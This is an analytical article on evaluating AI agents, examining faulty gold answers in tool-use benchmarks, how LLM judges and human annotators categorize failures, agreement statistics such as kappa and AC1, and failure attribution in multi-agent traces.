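In the Berkeley benchmark's longer tasks, the checker also compares the state of a simulated system with an expected state. Vaghasiya and colleagues looked at 50 of these tasks. Twenty-five had failed, 20 of them because the states differed. Some of the 20 were real failures in which the model had left out a required action. In others, the states differed only in punctuation or in details unrelated to the request.

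*Forethought* (2026), a paper on a reasoning system, offers a sensible rule for separating valid alternatives from errors in these tasks. It excuses a mismatch only if the model reached the same state by another valid path, differed only in formatting, or did some setup that the gold answer omits. An unrequested action that changes something is still an error. The paper reports that three experts spent about 89 hours on its review, the same figures that Vaghasiya and colleagues give for theirs, and it doesn't claim that the experts were independent of the system's developers. If both papers describe the same review, another team needs to confirm the 20% disagreement rate for the Berkeley benchmark.

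Agents that operate a computer through its screen face similar problems. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 failures from five benchmarks and found that 23 of the verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong. The evaluator had rejected a good result in 16 cases, and the task was broken in the other seven. The audit covered only failures, so it can't show how often the benchmarks pass a bad run.

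### What a judge does with a faulty gold call

In one of the faulty τ-bench tasks that Cuadron and colleagues describe, a customer exchanges a product. The shop's policy requires the customer to take a different option of the same product, but the gold call exchanges item 8069050545 for itself. An agent that follows the policy chooses item 3609437808. A judge that treats the gold call as the only standard must report this choice as a parameter error, and it must pass an agent that breaks the policy by exchanging the item for itself.

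In another task, the policy allows a compensation certificate for a delayed flight only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. The customer wants neither, but the gold answer includes a $150 certificate. An agent that correctly refuses to issue it would appear to have missed a necessary call. Wrong gold calls can produce any of the error categories, and they penalise the models that follow instructions best.

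Such errors also limit the score a good model can get. With 14% of ConFETTI's original gold labels wrong, a model that answered every request correctly would have scored about 86%, even with a judge that made no mistakes of its own. A judge that follows references more faithfully, as GPT-5 did in the tests by Lee and colleagues, wouldn't raise that limit.

A judge may also reject a correct value because the gold call is incomplete. Cuadron and colleagues mention customers who ask to "pay with the credit card" although they have several on file. The gold call contains only one card, so a judge that follows it will reject the others. A benchmark can avoid this by rewriting the request or listing every acceptable card. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the reference values in their own method may cause the same error. Two annotators checked 100 supposedly wrong values from each of two benchmarks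 and found that two in each sample could also be correct.

Running the gold calls again may not reveal a mistake. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors shared by the step that generates a reference answer and the step that replays it. If both misapply a rule in the same way, their results match and the error goes unnoticed.

Asking a language model to check each gold call is more promising, but the model shouldn't see the gold call first. When Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for errors in ConFETTI, they showed it both the conversation and the existing label. If GPT-5 favours stated values as the smaller judges do, it will have accepted some wrong labels that it would not have produced itself. A deriver that works out the value independently would avoid this. A person would then need to review only the cases where the derived value and the gold call differ,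 plus a sample of those where they match, in case both contain the same mistake.

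## A category that human raters shared and the judge did not

Even when the reference answer is right, a judge can miscategorize an error if it applies a category differently from human raters. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, November 2026) found such a category and traced most of the difference to the judge's prompt. The study covers mathematical reasoning, not tool calls, but it tests the same practice, in which a language model sorts failed outputs into categories and researchers compare models by how often each category occurs.

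Twelve models attempted school-level word problems in 11 languages. The 22 problems were variants of eight basic ones. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, received each question, the reference answer and the model's output, decided whether the answer was correct, and looked for evidence of three kinds of failure. Of the 2,316 graded outputs, 1,546 were failures.

### A detail noticed and then dropped

| Category | Beesetty's name | What happens |
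|---|---|---|
| Dropped detail | Compositional Collapse | The model notes something the problem requires, then leaves it out or misapplies it |
| Late error | Reasoning Drift | The early steps are right, but a later one introduces a mistake that spreads |
| Broken format | Format Instability | The output breaks an explicit format rule (one group of problems only) |
| Other | Mismodeling | The judge found no evidence for any of the above |

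The judge records evidence for each category separately, so one output can have evidence for several. A program then tests the categories in a fixed order and assigns the first that fits. Beesetty tested for dropped details first, and they were the most commonly assigned failure for all twelve models.

The definitions of the first two categories make them likely to overlap. Suppose a worker's hourly rate changes after two hours. A model mentions the change, calculates the pay for the first two hours correctly, and then uses the old rate for the rest. It has dropped a detail it mentioned and made a late error after correct early steps. In the study, 775 of the 1,546 failures (50.1%) fitted more than one category, and 761 of those fitted these two and no others. The weakest models raise the percentage, but it was still 39% among the eight models that solved at least 10% of the problems.

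### What the order of the tests changes

When Beesetty tested for late errors first and changed nothing else, late errors became the most common failure for eleven of the twelve models. "Other" can only come last, which leaves six possible orders for the remaining three categories. Across those six orders, the share of failures labelled as dropped details ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, and the share labelled as late errors ranged from 14.9% to 64.7%.

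When the dropped-detail category comes first, it receives every failure with any sign of a dropped detail, which is 76.4% of failures. When it comes last, it receives only the failures that fit no other category, so a dropped detail was the only problem found in 26.4% of failures. The difference of 50 percentage points consists of failures that showed a dropped detail and at least one other problem.

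The order of the categories can also reverse a comparison between models. When dropped details come first, they make up 90% of failures for Neural-Chat-7b and 64% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. When late errors come first, the published figures imply that dropped details make up about 18% and 33%. A much larger share of Neural-Chat's failures fit both categories, so its percentage falls more when the order changes.

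Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose most common failure stayed the same, and only 10.9% of its failures fitted more than one category. It also graded its own outputs. Its failures may really have been more distinct, or it may have judged doubtful cases differently when grading itself. The study can't separate these explanations.

The same problem arises when one request needs several tool calls. Suppose a user asks for a train to Hangzhou on Saturday and the weather there. If the model searches for Friday's trains and never checks the weather, it has made a parameter error and missed a call. Suppose that of 100 such failed requests, 20 have only a missed call, 30 have only a parameter error, and 50 have both.

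| Method of counting | Missed call | Parameter error |
|---|---|---|
| One label, missed calls tested first | 70% | 30% |
| One label, parameter errors tested first | 20% | 80% |
| All labels, as a share of the 100 failed requests | 70% | 80% |
| All labels, as a share of the 150 labels | 47% | 53% |

Fixing every parameter error would make 30 more requests succeed. Fixing every missed call would make only 20 more succeed, because the other 50 requests with missed calls would still have a wrong parameter. A developer who saw only the first row would nevertheless work on missed calls. A category's share when it comes last is therefore a good guide to what fixing it alone would achieve.

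Xu and colleagues test for missed calls first, so PluginEval's parameter error rates are minimums. Likewise, when an answer both fabricates output and ignores the result, the Qwen judge that Soni used counts it only as fabricated.

An order is easier to defend when each check presupposes the one before, as in the voice-assistant study. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) also does this, checking whether the function exists, then whether the arguments fit, then the sequence of calls, then the tracking of values between them. *ToolCritic* (2025) tries to label only the primary error, because a call made too early may cause missing arguments. Neither reason applies to the train and weather calls, which don't depend on each other, so nothing in the task makes one failure primary.

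The alternative is to keep every label. *UniACE* does this and reports each category as a share of all labels, as in the last row of the table. That removes the effect of order, but shares of failed requests are easier to use, because a reader can't tell from 47% that 70 of the 100 requests had a missed call.

Keeping every label also makes agreement harder to measure, because two raters may agree on only some of the labels. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, compare raters one category at a time and count it as agreement when both leave a category out. If there are four categories, and one rater marks a missed call and a parameter error while another marks only the missed call, they agree on three of the four. With ten categories, the same two raters would agree on nine of the ten. Adding categories that nobody uses therefore makes raters look more reliable.

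Agreement should be checked for each category, even when the overall coefficient corrects for chance. Menzner and Leidner show that an overall kappa-type coefficient is a weighted average of the coefficients for each category, with a weight of 2p(1 − p) for a category that raters apply to a share p of items. A category at 50% has a weight of 0.5, and one at 3% has a weight of about 0.06. Raters could therefore disagree about nearly every spurious call and hardly change the overall coefficient.

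### Agreement on the answer but not on the category

To check the judge, eleven native speakers, one per language, reviewed 179 outputs. They saw neither the judge's labels nor the name of the category. They first decided whether the final answer was correct. If it wasn't, they decided whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

Kappa between the reviewers and the judge was 0.93 on correctness. They disagreed on only four of 178 outputs, and in all four the text had been cut short. Kappa on dropped details was 0.09 among the 142 outputs that the reviewers considered wrong.

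| | Judge: dropped detail | Judge: no dropped detail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: dropped detail** | 38 | 14 | 52 |
| **Human: no dropped detail** | 56 | 34 | 90 |
| **Total** | 94 | 48 | 142 |

They gave the same label to 38 + 34 = 72 outputs, so Po is 72/142, or 0.507. The judge reported a dropped detail in 66.2% of the outputs and the humans in 36.6%, which gives the agreement expected by chance:

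Pe = 0.662 × 0.366 + 0.338 × 0.634 ≈ 0.457

kappa = (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457) ≈ 0.09

To check for the prevalence effect, Beesetty also calculated two coefficients that react less to rare labels. Both keep kappa's formula and replace Pe. The first, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa or PABAK, is the 2Po − 1 from PluginEval's audit, with chance agreement set at 0.5 whatever the raters do:

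PABAK = 2 × 0.507 − 1 ≈ 0.014

The second is AC1, by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It takes the average share p of items to which the two raters give the label, here (0.662 + 0.366)/2 = 0.514, and sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p):

Pe = 2 × 0.514 × 0.486 ≈ 0.4996

AC1 = (0.5070 − 0.4996) / (1 − 0.4996) ≈ 0.015

The other two coefficients are even lower than kappa. The judge used the label almost twice as often as the humans, which lowers the chance agreement used to calculate kappa, here to 0.457. Chance agreement is about 0.5 for the other two, and the raters' actual agreement was barely higher.

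These results rule out the prevalence effect as an explanation for the low kappa. With p so close to one half, though, AC1 and PABAK are nearly the same calculation, and both rescale the raw agreement of 51%, so they don't count as two further pieces of evidence.

The coefficients give different results when a label is rare. In the earlier example, a human finds three spurious calls among 100. One judge also reports three, but only one of them is correct, and another judge reports none.

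| | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that finds one of the three | 96% | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Judge that never reports a spurious call | 97% | 0 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

PABAK and AC1 both give the higher score to the judge that does nothing. In one example from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), two raters agree on 90 of 100 items but never both assign the rarer label. Kappa is −0.05 and AC1 is 0.89. The paper treats the low kappa as a paradox that a good coefficient should avoid, but for a judge meant to find rare failures, the low value seems more useful. Menzner and Leidner regard the coefficients as measuring different things and advise researchers to choose the main one before seeing the results.

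### The same judge with the reviewers' instructions

A kappa of 0.09 could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or that this judge applies it differently from people. Comparing the judge with one set of human labels doesn't show which is true, so Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language label the same 142 outputs without seeing any earlier labels.

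The second reviewers marked 21 outputs as "unclear". On the other 121, kappa was 0.66 between the two human rounds and no higher than 0.09 between either round and the judge. People could apply the category, but the judge did not apply it the way they did.

Beesetty then gave the same judge model the reviewers' instructions word for word and had it label the 142 outputs again.

| Pair | Outputs | Raw agreement | Kappa |
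|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 and human 2 | 121 | 83.5% | 0.66 |
| Judge with original prompt and human 1 | 121 | 50.4% | 0.07 |
| Judge with original prompt and human 2 | 121 | 52.1% | 0.09 |
| Judge with human instructions and human 1 | 106 | 77.4% | 0.54 |
| Judge with human instructions and human 2 | 106 | 82.1% | 0.64 |
| Judge with each of the two prompts | 106 | 58.5% | 0.20 |

With the new instructions, the judge reported dropped details in 44% of the outputs, close to the humans' 40% to 42%. Its new labels matched those of people it had never been compared with far better than they matched its own earlier labels, so the earlier prompt had caused most of the disagreement.

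The prompts differed in four ways. The original one covered details that the model had "noticed or invented", while the human instructions covered only noticed ones. The judge had to look for every kind of failure in every output, whereas the reviewers answered one yes-or-no question about answers they had already judged wrong. The original prompt also gave no example, and it stressed grading against the reference answer. Beesetty changed all four at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

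Another study, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), suggests that telling a judge what to look for can have a large effect. It planted errors in explanations of moral judgements about pictures, so the right label for each explanation was known in advance. A judge then looked for the errors with three different prompts.

| Prompt | Missing steps found | Contradictions found | Invented details found | False alarms on sound explanations |
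|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only whether there is an error | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Defines the three error types | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Also asks it to check for missing steps | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Giving the judge definitions more than doubled the share of missing steps it found and caused no extra false alarms. Telling it to look for missing steps added 11 points, but it then flagged half of the sound explanations and overlooked more errors of other kinds. Beesetty's original judge may have overused its category for a similar reason, since its prompt asked it to look for dropped details in every output. A judge told to check every trace for missed calls might also report too many of them.

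The human kappa of 0.66 comes from only 121 outputs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.51 to 0.79. It also leaves out the 21 "unclear" outputs, which at least one person found hard. Counting them all as "no dropped detail" gives a kappa of 0.65, and counting them all as dropped details gives 0.47, which is still far above the original judge's. The first reviewers also had a "not sure" option but never used it, so they may have guessed where the second group abstained.

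Both groups of reviewers also read the same example, in which a model calculates a quantity and then omits it from the last step. They may have agreed partly because the example led them all to the same narrow reading of the category. The judge received this example along with the human instructions, so the example may explain its improvement too. The improvement would still be useful to a developer who wants a judge to apply a definition as the annotators do. But 0.66 applies to the category together with its example, and a third group given a different example might agree less.

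The small gap between 0.64 and 0.66 also makes the judge look a little better than it is. The judge called some outputs unclear, which left 106 for the comparison instead of 121, and Beesetty doesn't report how well the two humans agreed on those 106. If the humans also tended to disagree on the outputs the judge called unclear, their agreement on the remaining 106 would be higher than 0.66. With the first group of reviewers, the judge's agreement was only 0.54.

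Comparing the judge with other models would not have revealed the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the original prompt, had an agreement of 0.33 with the judge and of 0.06 and 0.09 with the two humans. A researcher with only the two models' labels would have seen modest agreement and might have blamed the category.

Disagreement sometimes comes from the category itself. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled political texts using written definitions. For one concept, an adversary's domestic politics, three human coders had an agreement of only about 0.27 on a scale similar to kappa. After the researchers added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, their agreement rose to 0.64, and several recent language models agreed with the humans at between 0.54 and 0.64.

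The three coders were the researchers themselves and labelled the same texts twice, so some of their improvement may have come from familiarity with the texts. The models had only the new definition to go on, so their improvement is better evidence that the definition helped. Two small models did worse with the longer definition, so clearer instructions help only judges that can follow them.

Only the agreement between human raters shows whether to try rewriting the judge's prompt or the category itself. Rewriting the prompt to match the original human instructions would have achieved little in Nakamura's case, because the raters didn't agree on what those instructions meant. In Beesetty's case, the raters already shared the category, so rewriting it would have been wasted effort.

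### A clause missing from two translations

When the judge and the first reviewers disagreed, usually only the judge had marked a dropped detail (56 outputs, compared with 14 where only the reviewer had). Overall, the judge used the label 1.81 times as often as the reviewers did, which looks like a general bias.

When Beesetty split the results by language, the excess came almost entirely from Telugu, Swahili and Bengali. Bengali and Telugu appeared in only one group of outputs, which was based on two versions of a single problem and had a very different pattern from the rest.

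| | Outputs | Judge: dropped detail | Human: dropped detail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two-problem group | 57 | 80.7% | 19.3% | 4.18 |
| All other problems | 85 | 56.5% | 48.2% | 1.17 |

The problem is to find what percentage of a group of puppies have spots. In English, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", so all 702 of his puppies are spotted and the correct answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese versions have only "13 puppies", so the answer based on their text is 99 out of 900, or 11%, which the Bengali outputs typically gave.

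All twelve models scored zero on these problems in both languages. Measured against the judge's reference answer of 89%, a model that left 702 spotted puppies out of its count had dropped a detail. The judge reported a dropped detail in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese outputs, while one group of reviewers reported it in four and the other in eight. One reviewer, who did not know about the first analysis, noted that the model had counted Ibrahim's puppies as unspotted because the question never mentioned spots.

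The translation error therefore looked like a finding about how models reason, and in Bengali it made the models look weaker in a language with less training data.

Beesetty had used an automatic check that compared the numbers in each translation. It revealed other mistakes, such as a Chinese problem in which eight vacant flats in each building had become all of them. But it missed this fault because deleting "with spots" doesn't change any numbers.

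Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, used a check that probably would have caught it. They reviewed any translated question that most strong models failed. In the older benchmark they examined, GPT-5 had scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English. After they corrected the questions and the program that reads numbers from the answers, the gap fell to 1.2 points. Their method also misses some errors. One translation had changed Tuesday to Thursday, but most models guessed the intended meaning and answered correctly, so the error was found only when someone read the question.

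Removing the two-problem group brings the totals closer, but the judge and the humans still often disagree about individual outputs. On the other 85 outputs, the judge reported 48 dropped details and the humans 41, yet kappa was only 0.18. The published figures imply that the judge alone reported a dropped detail in 21 of these outputs and the humans alone in 14, so they disagreed on 35. These disagreements partly cancelled out in the totals, so a developer who compared only the two rates would have found the judge satisfactory.

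An early look at the data would also have been misleading, because the first six languages to come back happened to be the ones in which the models did best. In those languages, the judge's rate was 62% and the humans' was 59%.

Each language had only one reviewer per round, so a strict reviewer could produce the same gap as a damaged translation. The Swahili reviewer found dropped details in 18% of outputs and the judge found them in 82%, and the data don't explain the difference. Beesetty also reviewed the Telugu outputs in the first round. Splitting the results by language showed which questions to read, and reading those questions provided the proof.

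### High human agreement and an unchecked judge

*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, July 2026) has the stronger human result but the weaker check of its judge. It tests whether quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, changes how models reason even when accuracy holds up. Its judge, Llama-3.3-70B, sorted 30,000 outputs from five models into six categories.

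Two human annotators labelled 300 of the outputs and agreed on 279, for a kappa of 0.91. All 21 disagreements were about whether the model had shown enough of its working in a correct answer. The annotators agreed on every label in the four categories of wrong answer.

A second language model then labelled another 600 outputs, and the two judges agreed on 71.3% of them. The average hides very large differences.

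| Category | Outputs | The two judges agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, sound reasoning | 227 | 90.3% |
| Correct answer, incomplete reasoning | 73 | 82.2% |
| Wrong answer, skipped steps | 155 | 80.6% |
| Wrong answer, false assumption accepted | 85 | 38.8% |
| Wrong answer, needless steps after the right result | 13 | 7.7% |
| Wrong answer, early error that spreads | 36 | 0% |

The judges had the most trouble with categories on which the humans never disagreed. As in Beesetty's study, people can agree on how to apply a category while a judge applies it differently, so a high human kappa is not evidence about the judge's labels. At least one of the two judges must be unreliable on the last three categories, but their disagreement doesn't show which.

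This affects the study's main claim about errors. In the smallest model, the strongest quantization raised skipped steps from 44% to 78% of wrong answers, while early errors that spread fell from 15.8% to 0.2%. Oladri and colleagues treat the fall as only suggestive because the judges never agreed on that category, and the rise as more robust because the judges agreed on about 81% of skipped steps.

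But these are shares of the same wrong answers, so skipped steps can gain 34 points only if the other three categories, on which the judges mostly disagreed, lose 34 between them. The same judge labelled the outputs before and after quantization, so something in the outputs probably changed. It is unclear how much of the change was in the reasoning and how much was in how the judge applied the categories.

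Two of the study's examples add to the doubt. In one, a model calculates that a car going 60 miles per hour travels 150 miles in 2.5 hours. In the other, Sam has 12 marbles, John has three times as many, and the model gives the total as 48. Both answers are right, but the paper lists them as wrong answers, one with skipped steps and the other with an early error that spreads.

Oladri and colleagues don't report how often their judge agreed with the two annotators. The 300 outputs came from the set that the judge had already labelled, so the comparison would need no new annotation.

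## Labelling long runs: MAST, TRAIL and disagreement over where a failure began

A tool call is short enough to read in one go, but the trace of a long task may run to thousands of lines. In it, several agents may pass work to one another and make mistakes, some of which they correct. Annotators have to decide which events were errors, what kind of error each was and where the failure began. They may agree on one of these questions but not on the others.

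Suppose on Thursday, 10 December 2026, a user asks a team of four agents to find a train from Shanghai to Hangzhou for this Saturday and email the departure time to Li.

| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the search agent for trains on Friday, 11 December |
| 2 | Search agent | Searches for 11 December and reports a train at 9:10 |
| 3 | Checker | Reads the request and the result, and approves the result |
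| 4 | Email agent | Emails "9:10" to Li |

The planner got the date wrong, but the checker had the request and could have caught the mistake. One annotator might blame the planner, another might blame the checker, and a third might list both.

### MAST: which failures occurred in a run

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), published by Cemri, Pan and colleagues in 2025, labels the run as a whole. They used grounded theory, which develops categories from the material instead of fixing them beforehand. Six experts read traces from seven open-source systems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and one version of the paper reports 150 of them while another reports 200.

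The result was 14 failure modes in three groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent disobeys the task, repeats a step or loses the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification |
| Task verification | The system accepts a result without checking it properly |

A run can have several of these labels. The train example would probably get one for the planner's date and one for the checker's approval.

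Three of the experts labelled 15 traces independently and reached a kappa of 0.88. They worked in rounds and revised the definitions as they went, so the figure measures agreement among people who had shaped the categories together. The same is true of the figure Xiong and colleagues reached for parameter failures. The scheme also changed a good deal from an earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, which had 18 failure modes in four groups.

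Cemri and colleagues then had an LLM judge apply the scheme. Its accuracy against the experts' labels was 94% and its kappa 0.77, according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult stronger models. If both figures come from the same yes-or-no decisions about whether each failure mode occurred, they also reveal how common the failures were:

Pe = (0.94 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.74

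Two raters who each answer "yes" 15% of the time would agree about 74% of the time by chance (0.15² + 0.85² ≈ 0.74). Across 14 modes, a 15% rate is about two failures per trace. A judge that never reported a failure would have an accuracy of about 85%, so 94% is less impressive than it looks. If the judge and the experts said "yes" equally often, the judge found about 80% of the failures the experts marked.

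At the same rate, the experts' 15 traces would have contained only about 30 failures, or roughly two for each mode. So the kappa of 0.88 is reasonable evidence of agreement on the scheme as a whole, but almost none for any single mode.

### Using MAST on other systems

Researchers who reuse MAST usually let a language model assign the labels, and some have rechecked them. In *Ask Your Advisor*, the recheck gave the same primary label in 87.5% of cases. That figure isn't necessarily worse than the original judge's 94%, because most of the 94% comes from correctly marking failure modes as absent, whereas matching the primary label means picking the same mode out of 14.

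Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, did a more thorough check with people. They reduced MAST to four categories that an annotator can recognise in a trace:

- An agent breaks a constraint.
- It repeats itself without making progress.
- It leaves a runtime problem unresolved.
- Its plan, action and outcome contradict each other.

Three annotators practised on reference examples and then independently labelled 536 failed runs, mostly web tasks. Their Fleiss' kappa on the primary category was only 0.62, although they had far fewer categories than MAST's experts.

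Part of the difference probably comes from having to choose one primary category, since an agent that repeats a forbidden action fits two of the four categories. The annotators also had not written the categories themselves. A fourth annotator reviewed every run and decided its final categories. In 21% of runs, these differed from the combined labels of the first three annotators.

Some of MAST's failure modes can occur only in certain systems. An agent can't ignore another agent's input if the two never communicate, so a design with less communication will show fewer such failures, whatever the quality of its agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that belong to different people and keep their own private records. Three MAST modes, including loss of conversation history, don't apply there because they depend on a shared process. MAST also has no modes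 for some failures that occur in that setting, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has the needed ability.

A judge also needs to see the run. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, gave three more judge models only the final response and the correct answer. The judges disagreed about the type of failure even though they had identical inputs and definitions. This is unsurprising, because in the train example "9:10" and the correct time don't show whether the planner, the search agent or the timetable was at fault.

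### TRAIL: naming and locating every error

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark each error where it occurs in a trace. Each trace consists of spans, recorded units of activity such as a single model call or tool call. The errors fall into three groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Invented facts or tool outputs, misread results, choice of the wrong tool, bad formatting, ignored instructions |
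| Planning and coordination | Forgotten context, needless repetition of calls, drifting from the goal, poor division of work |
| System execution | Missing access keys, rate limits, timeouts, wrongly defined tools |

TRAIL has 148 traces with 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trace. Most of the traces come from GAIA, a set of research questions that need web searches, and the rest from SWE-bench, a set of faults in real software for agents to fix. Bad formatting and ignored instructions make up 42% of the errors, while execution errors are rare.

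Four annotators with experience in software and debugging labelled the traces. Reviewers then checked 63 of them and changed 5.6% of the SWE-bench spans and 5.3% of the GAIA spans. Deshpande and colleagues take this as high agreement between annotators, but it is a weaker test than independent labelling because the reviewers were correcting existing labels and may have been anchored by them. PluginEval's audit carries the same risk.

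Most spans also have no error to disagree about. Annotators marked errors in 575 of the 1,987 spans (29%). If the reviewed traces were typical, about 330 of their spans had errors. The reviewers changed about 62 spans, equivalent to nearly a fifth of that number.

The judges in the 2025 study read a whole trace and listed its errors. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the category and the location right for 18% of errors on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench. Three of the eight judges couldn't process the SWE-bench part because its traces were too long.

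In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (May 2026), Madvil, Dym and colleagues tried newer models and a different method. In their framework, GPT-5.4 judges each span separately, and some further checks cover the whole run, such as whether the agent followed its plan. Another model translates the results into TRAIL's categories. The category score in the table is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the judge finds most of the annotated errors and reports few others. Each cell gives the GAIA result and then the SWE-bench result.

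| Judge | Category F1 | Location correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 0.39 / 0.15 | 55% / 24% | 18% / 5% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 0.43 / 0.50 | 29% / 7% | 15% / 1% |
| GPT-5.4, mainly span by span | 0.55 / 0.70 | 82% / 86% | 62% / 64% |

The same model could often identify the kinds of error in a SWE-bench run when given the whole trace, but it could almost never locate them.

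The whole-trace location scores are too low for difficulty alone to explain. Madvil and colleagues define the score as the share of reported spans that annotators had also marked. Annotators marked 39% of the GAIA spans and 19% of the SWE-bench spans, so a judge picking spans at random would beat GPT-5.4 on both. Perhaps GPT-5.4 miscopied span identifiers or pointed to a span next to the marked one.

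### Where the annotations are inconsistent

Madvil and colleagues give an example in which a neighbouring span would be just as good an answer. An agent repeatedly calls a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. In two steps, the annotation places the error on the tool span, where the call fails. In the next two, it places the same error on the model span, where the agent wrote the bad arguments. A judge that always chose the same kind of span would lose half the points for these steps.

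The categories overlap too. One agent was supposed to use a search agent but answered from memory. The annotation labels this both as drifting from the goal (high impact) and as ignoring an instruction (medium impact). TRAIL counts the first as a planning error and the second as a reasoning error, so one decision adds to the totals of two of its three groups. In other cases, according to the critique, the annotator's explanation contradicts the text of the marked span.

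Deepchecks employees wrote the paper while the company was testing its own framework on this benchmark, and they describe examples without counting how often such problems occur. Their results suggest that annotators did not often switch between model and tool spans for the same error, because a framework with one consistent rule could hardly have matched them on 86% of reported locations if they had. The overlapping categories may be the bigger problem, since even the framework's category scores are well below 1.

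### One agent and one decisive step

A developer with six annotated errors still has to decide which one to fix. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore look for the single agent and step that caused each failure. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

They define the decisive error by imagining a correction. Take a failed run and replace the action at step *t* with a correct one. Leave everything before it unchanged, and adjust the later actions accordingly. If the run now succeeds, the error at step *t* is decisive:

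decisive(*t*) = 1 if the original run fails and the run corrected at *t* succeeds, otherwise 0

If several errors are decisive, the earliest one counts. In the train example, the run would have succeeded if the planner had used the correct date, or if the checker had rejected the result and asked for a new search. Both errors are decisive, but the planner's counts because it came first, at step 1.

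Read literally, the definition selects the first mistake of any kind. Zhang and colleagues say that the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". If every later action is correct, fixing the first mistake in a run will always produce a success, even if the agents had already recovered from that mistake and failed for another reason. But Zhang and colleagues also describe annotators as choosing the most severe mistake, which may come much later.

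Three experts divided the failures among themselves and spent about 84 hours in total annotating them. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations. They discussed these until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work and settled any remaining differences the same way. The published dataset has one answer per failure and doesn't show which answers were disputed.

The judges, all based on GPT-4o, used three methods. One read the whole log at once, one read it step by step and stopped at the first mistake it found, and one repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the error. The table averages the published results over automatically generated and hand-built systems, and over tests where the judge was and wasn't given the correct final answer.

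| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The 53.5% and 14.2% that the paper's summary attributes to "the best method" come from two different methods. The method that is best at naming the agent does worse than chance at finding the step, and even the best step accuracy is less than three points above chance.

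A judge that picks a step close to the annotated one may still help a developer. In the hand-built system, whose logs have up to 130 steps, the judge that read the whole log at once picked a step within five of the annotated one in 43% of cases.

These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, but the form of the task has not changed. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) also train their judge to identify one agent and the earliest decisive step.

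### Keeping the annotators' answers separate

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) disputes that a failure has one correct attribution. Its dataset, MP-Bench, contains 289 runs from the same kinds of system and the same two sources of tasks as Who&When. Three experts independently reviewed every run and recorded, for each step, whether it contributed to the failure, why, and what the agent should have done instead. They were not asked to reach a consensus.

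All three experts marked 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The experts disagree partly because a task can have several good strategies. For example, an expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will mark an early decision to write code, while an expert who accepts that decision will mark a later mistake in the code.

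The figure of 16.2% sounds worse than the underlying agreement. It leaves out every step that all three considered harmless, and one dissenter is enough to exclude a step. Per 1,000 marked steps, the experts made about 1,603 marks in total. When one expert marked a step, a given colleague had marked it too about 48% of the time:

(2 × 486 + 1 × 556) / (2 × 1,603) ≈ 0.48

The 486 marks are on steps that all three experts chose, and the 556 are on steps that only two chose. Two experts who find only half of each other's errors still disagree a lot, but less than one would expect from the 16.2% figure.

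In and colleagues treat the differences as perspectives, but some are probably oversights. A hand-built run has 33 steps on average and took an expert about half an hour to label, so an expert could easily miss an error that they would accept if a colleague pointed it out. Showing each expert the others' marks afterwards, and asking which ones they reject, would separate oversights from differences in perspective. It would be safest to store the independent answers first, because a discussion to consensus overwrites them.

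The runs that Luan and colleagues annotated show how much the instructions matter. Their three annotators also worked independently, but each had to choose a single step, the earliest one that the trace shows to be at fault and where someone could intervene.

| | Who&When | MP-Bench | Luan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What annotators choose | One decisive step | Every step that contributed | The earliest step where one could intervene |
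| How the answer is settled | Discussion until all agree | Answers kept separate | A fourth annotator decides |
| Agreement before that | Not given as a single figure | All three on 16.2% of marked steps | All three on 73.9% of runs |

These annotators agreed more readily on where the problem was than on how to categorize it, although the last two percentages can't be compared directly because one counts steps and the other counts runs. Still, the 73.9% figure shows that people with a clear rule and some practice can often find the same step in a long trace. In 95.9% of runs, at least two of the three annotators chose the same step.

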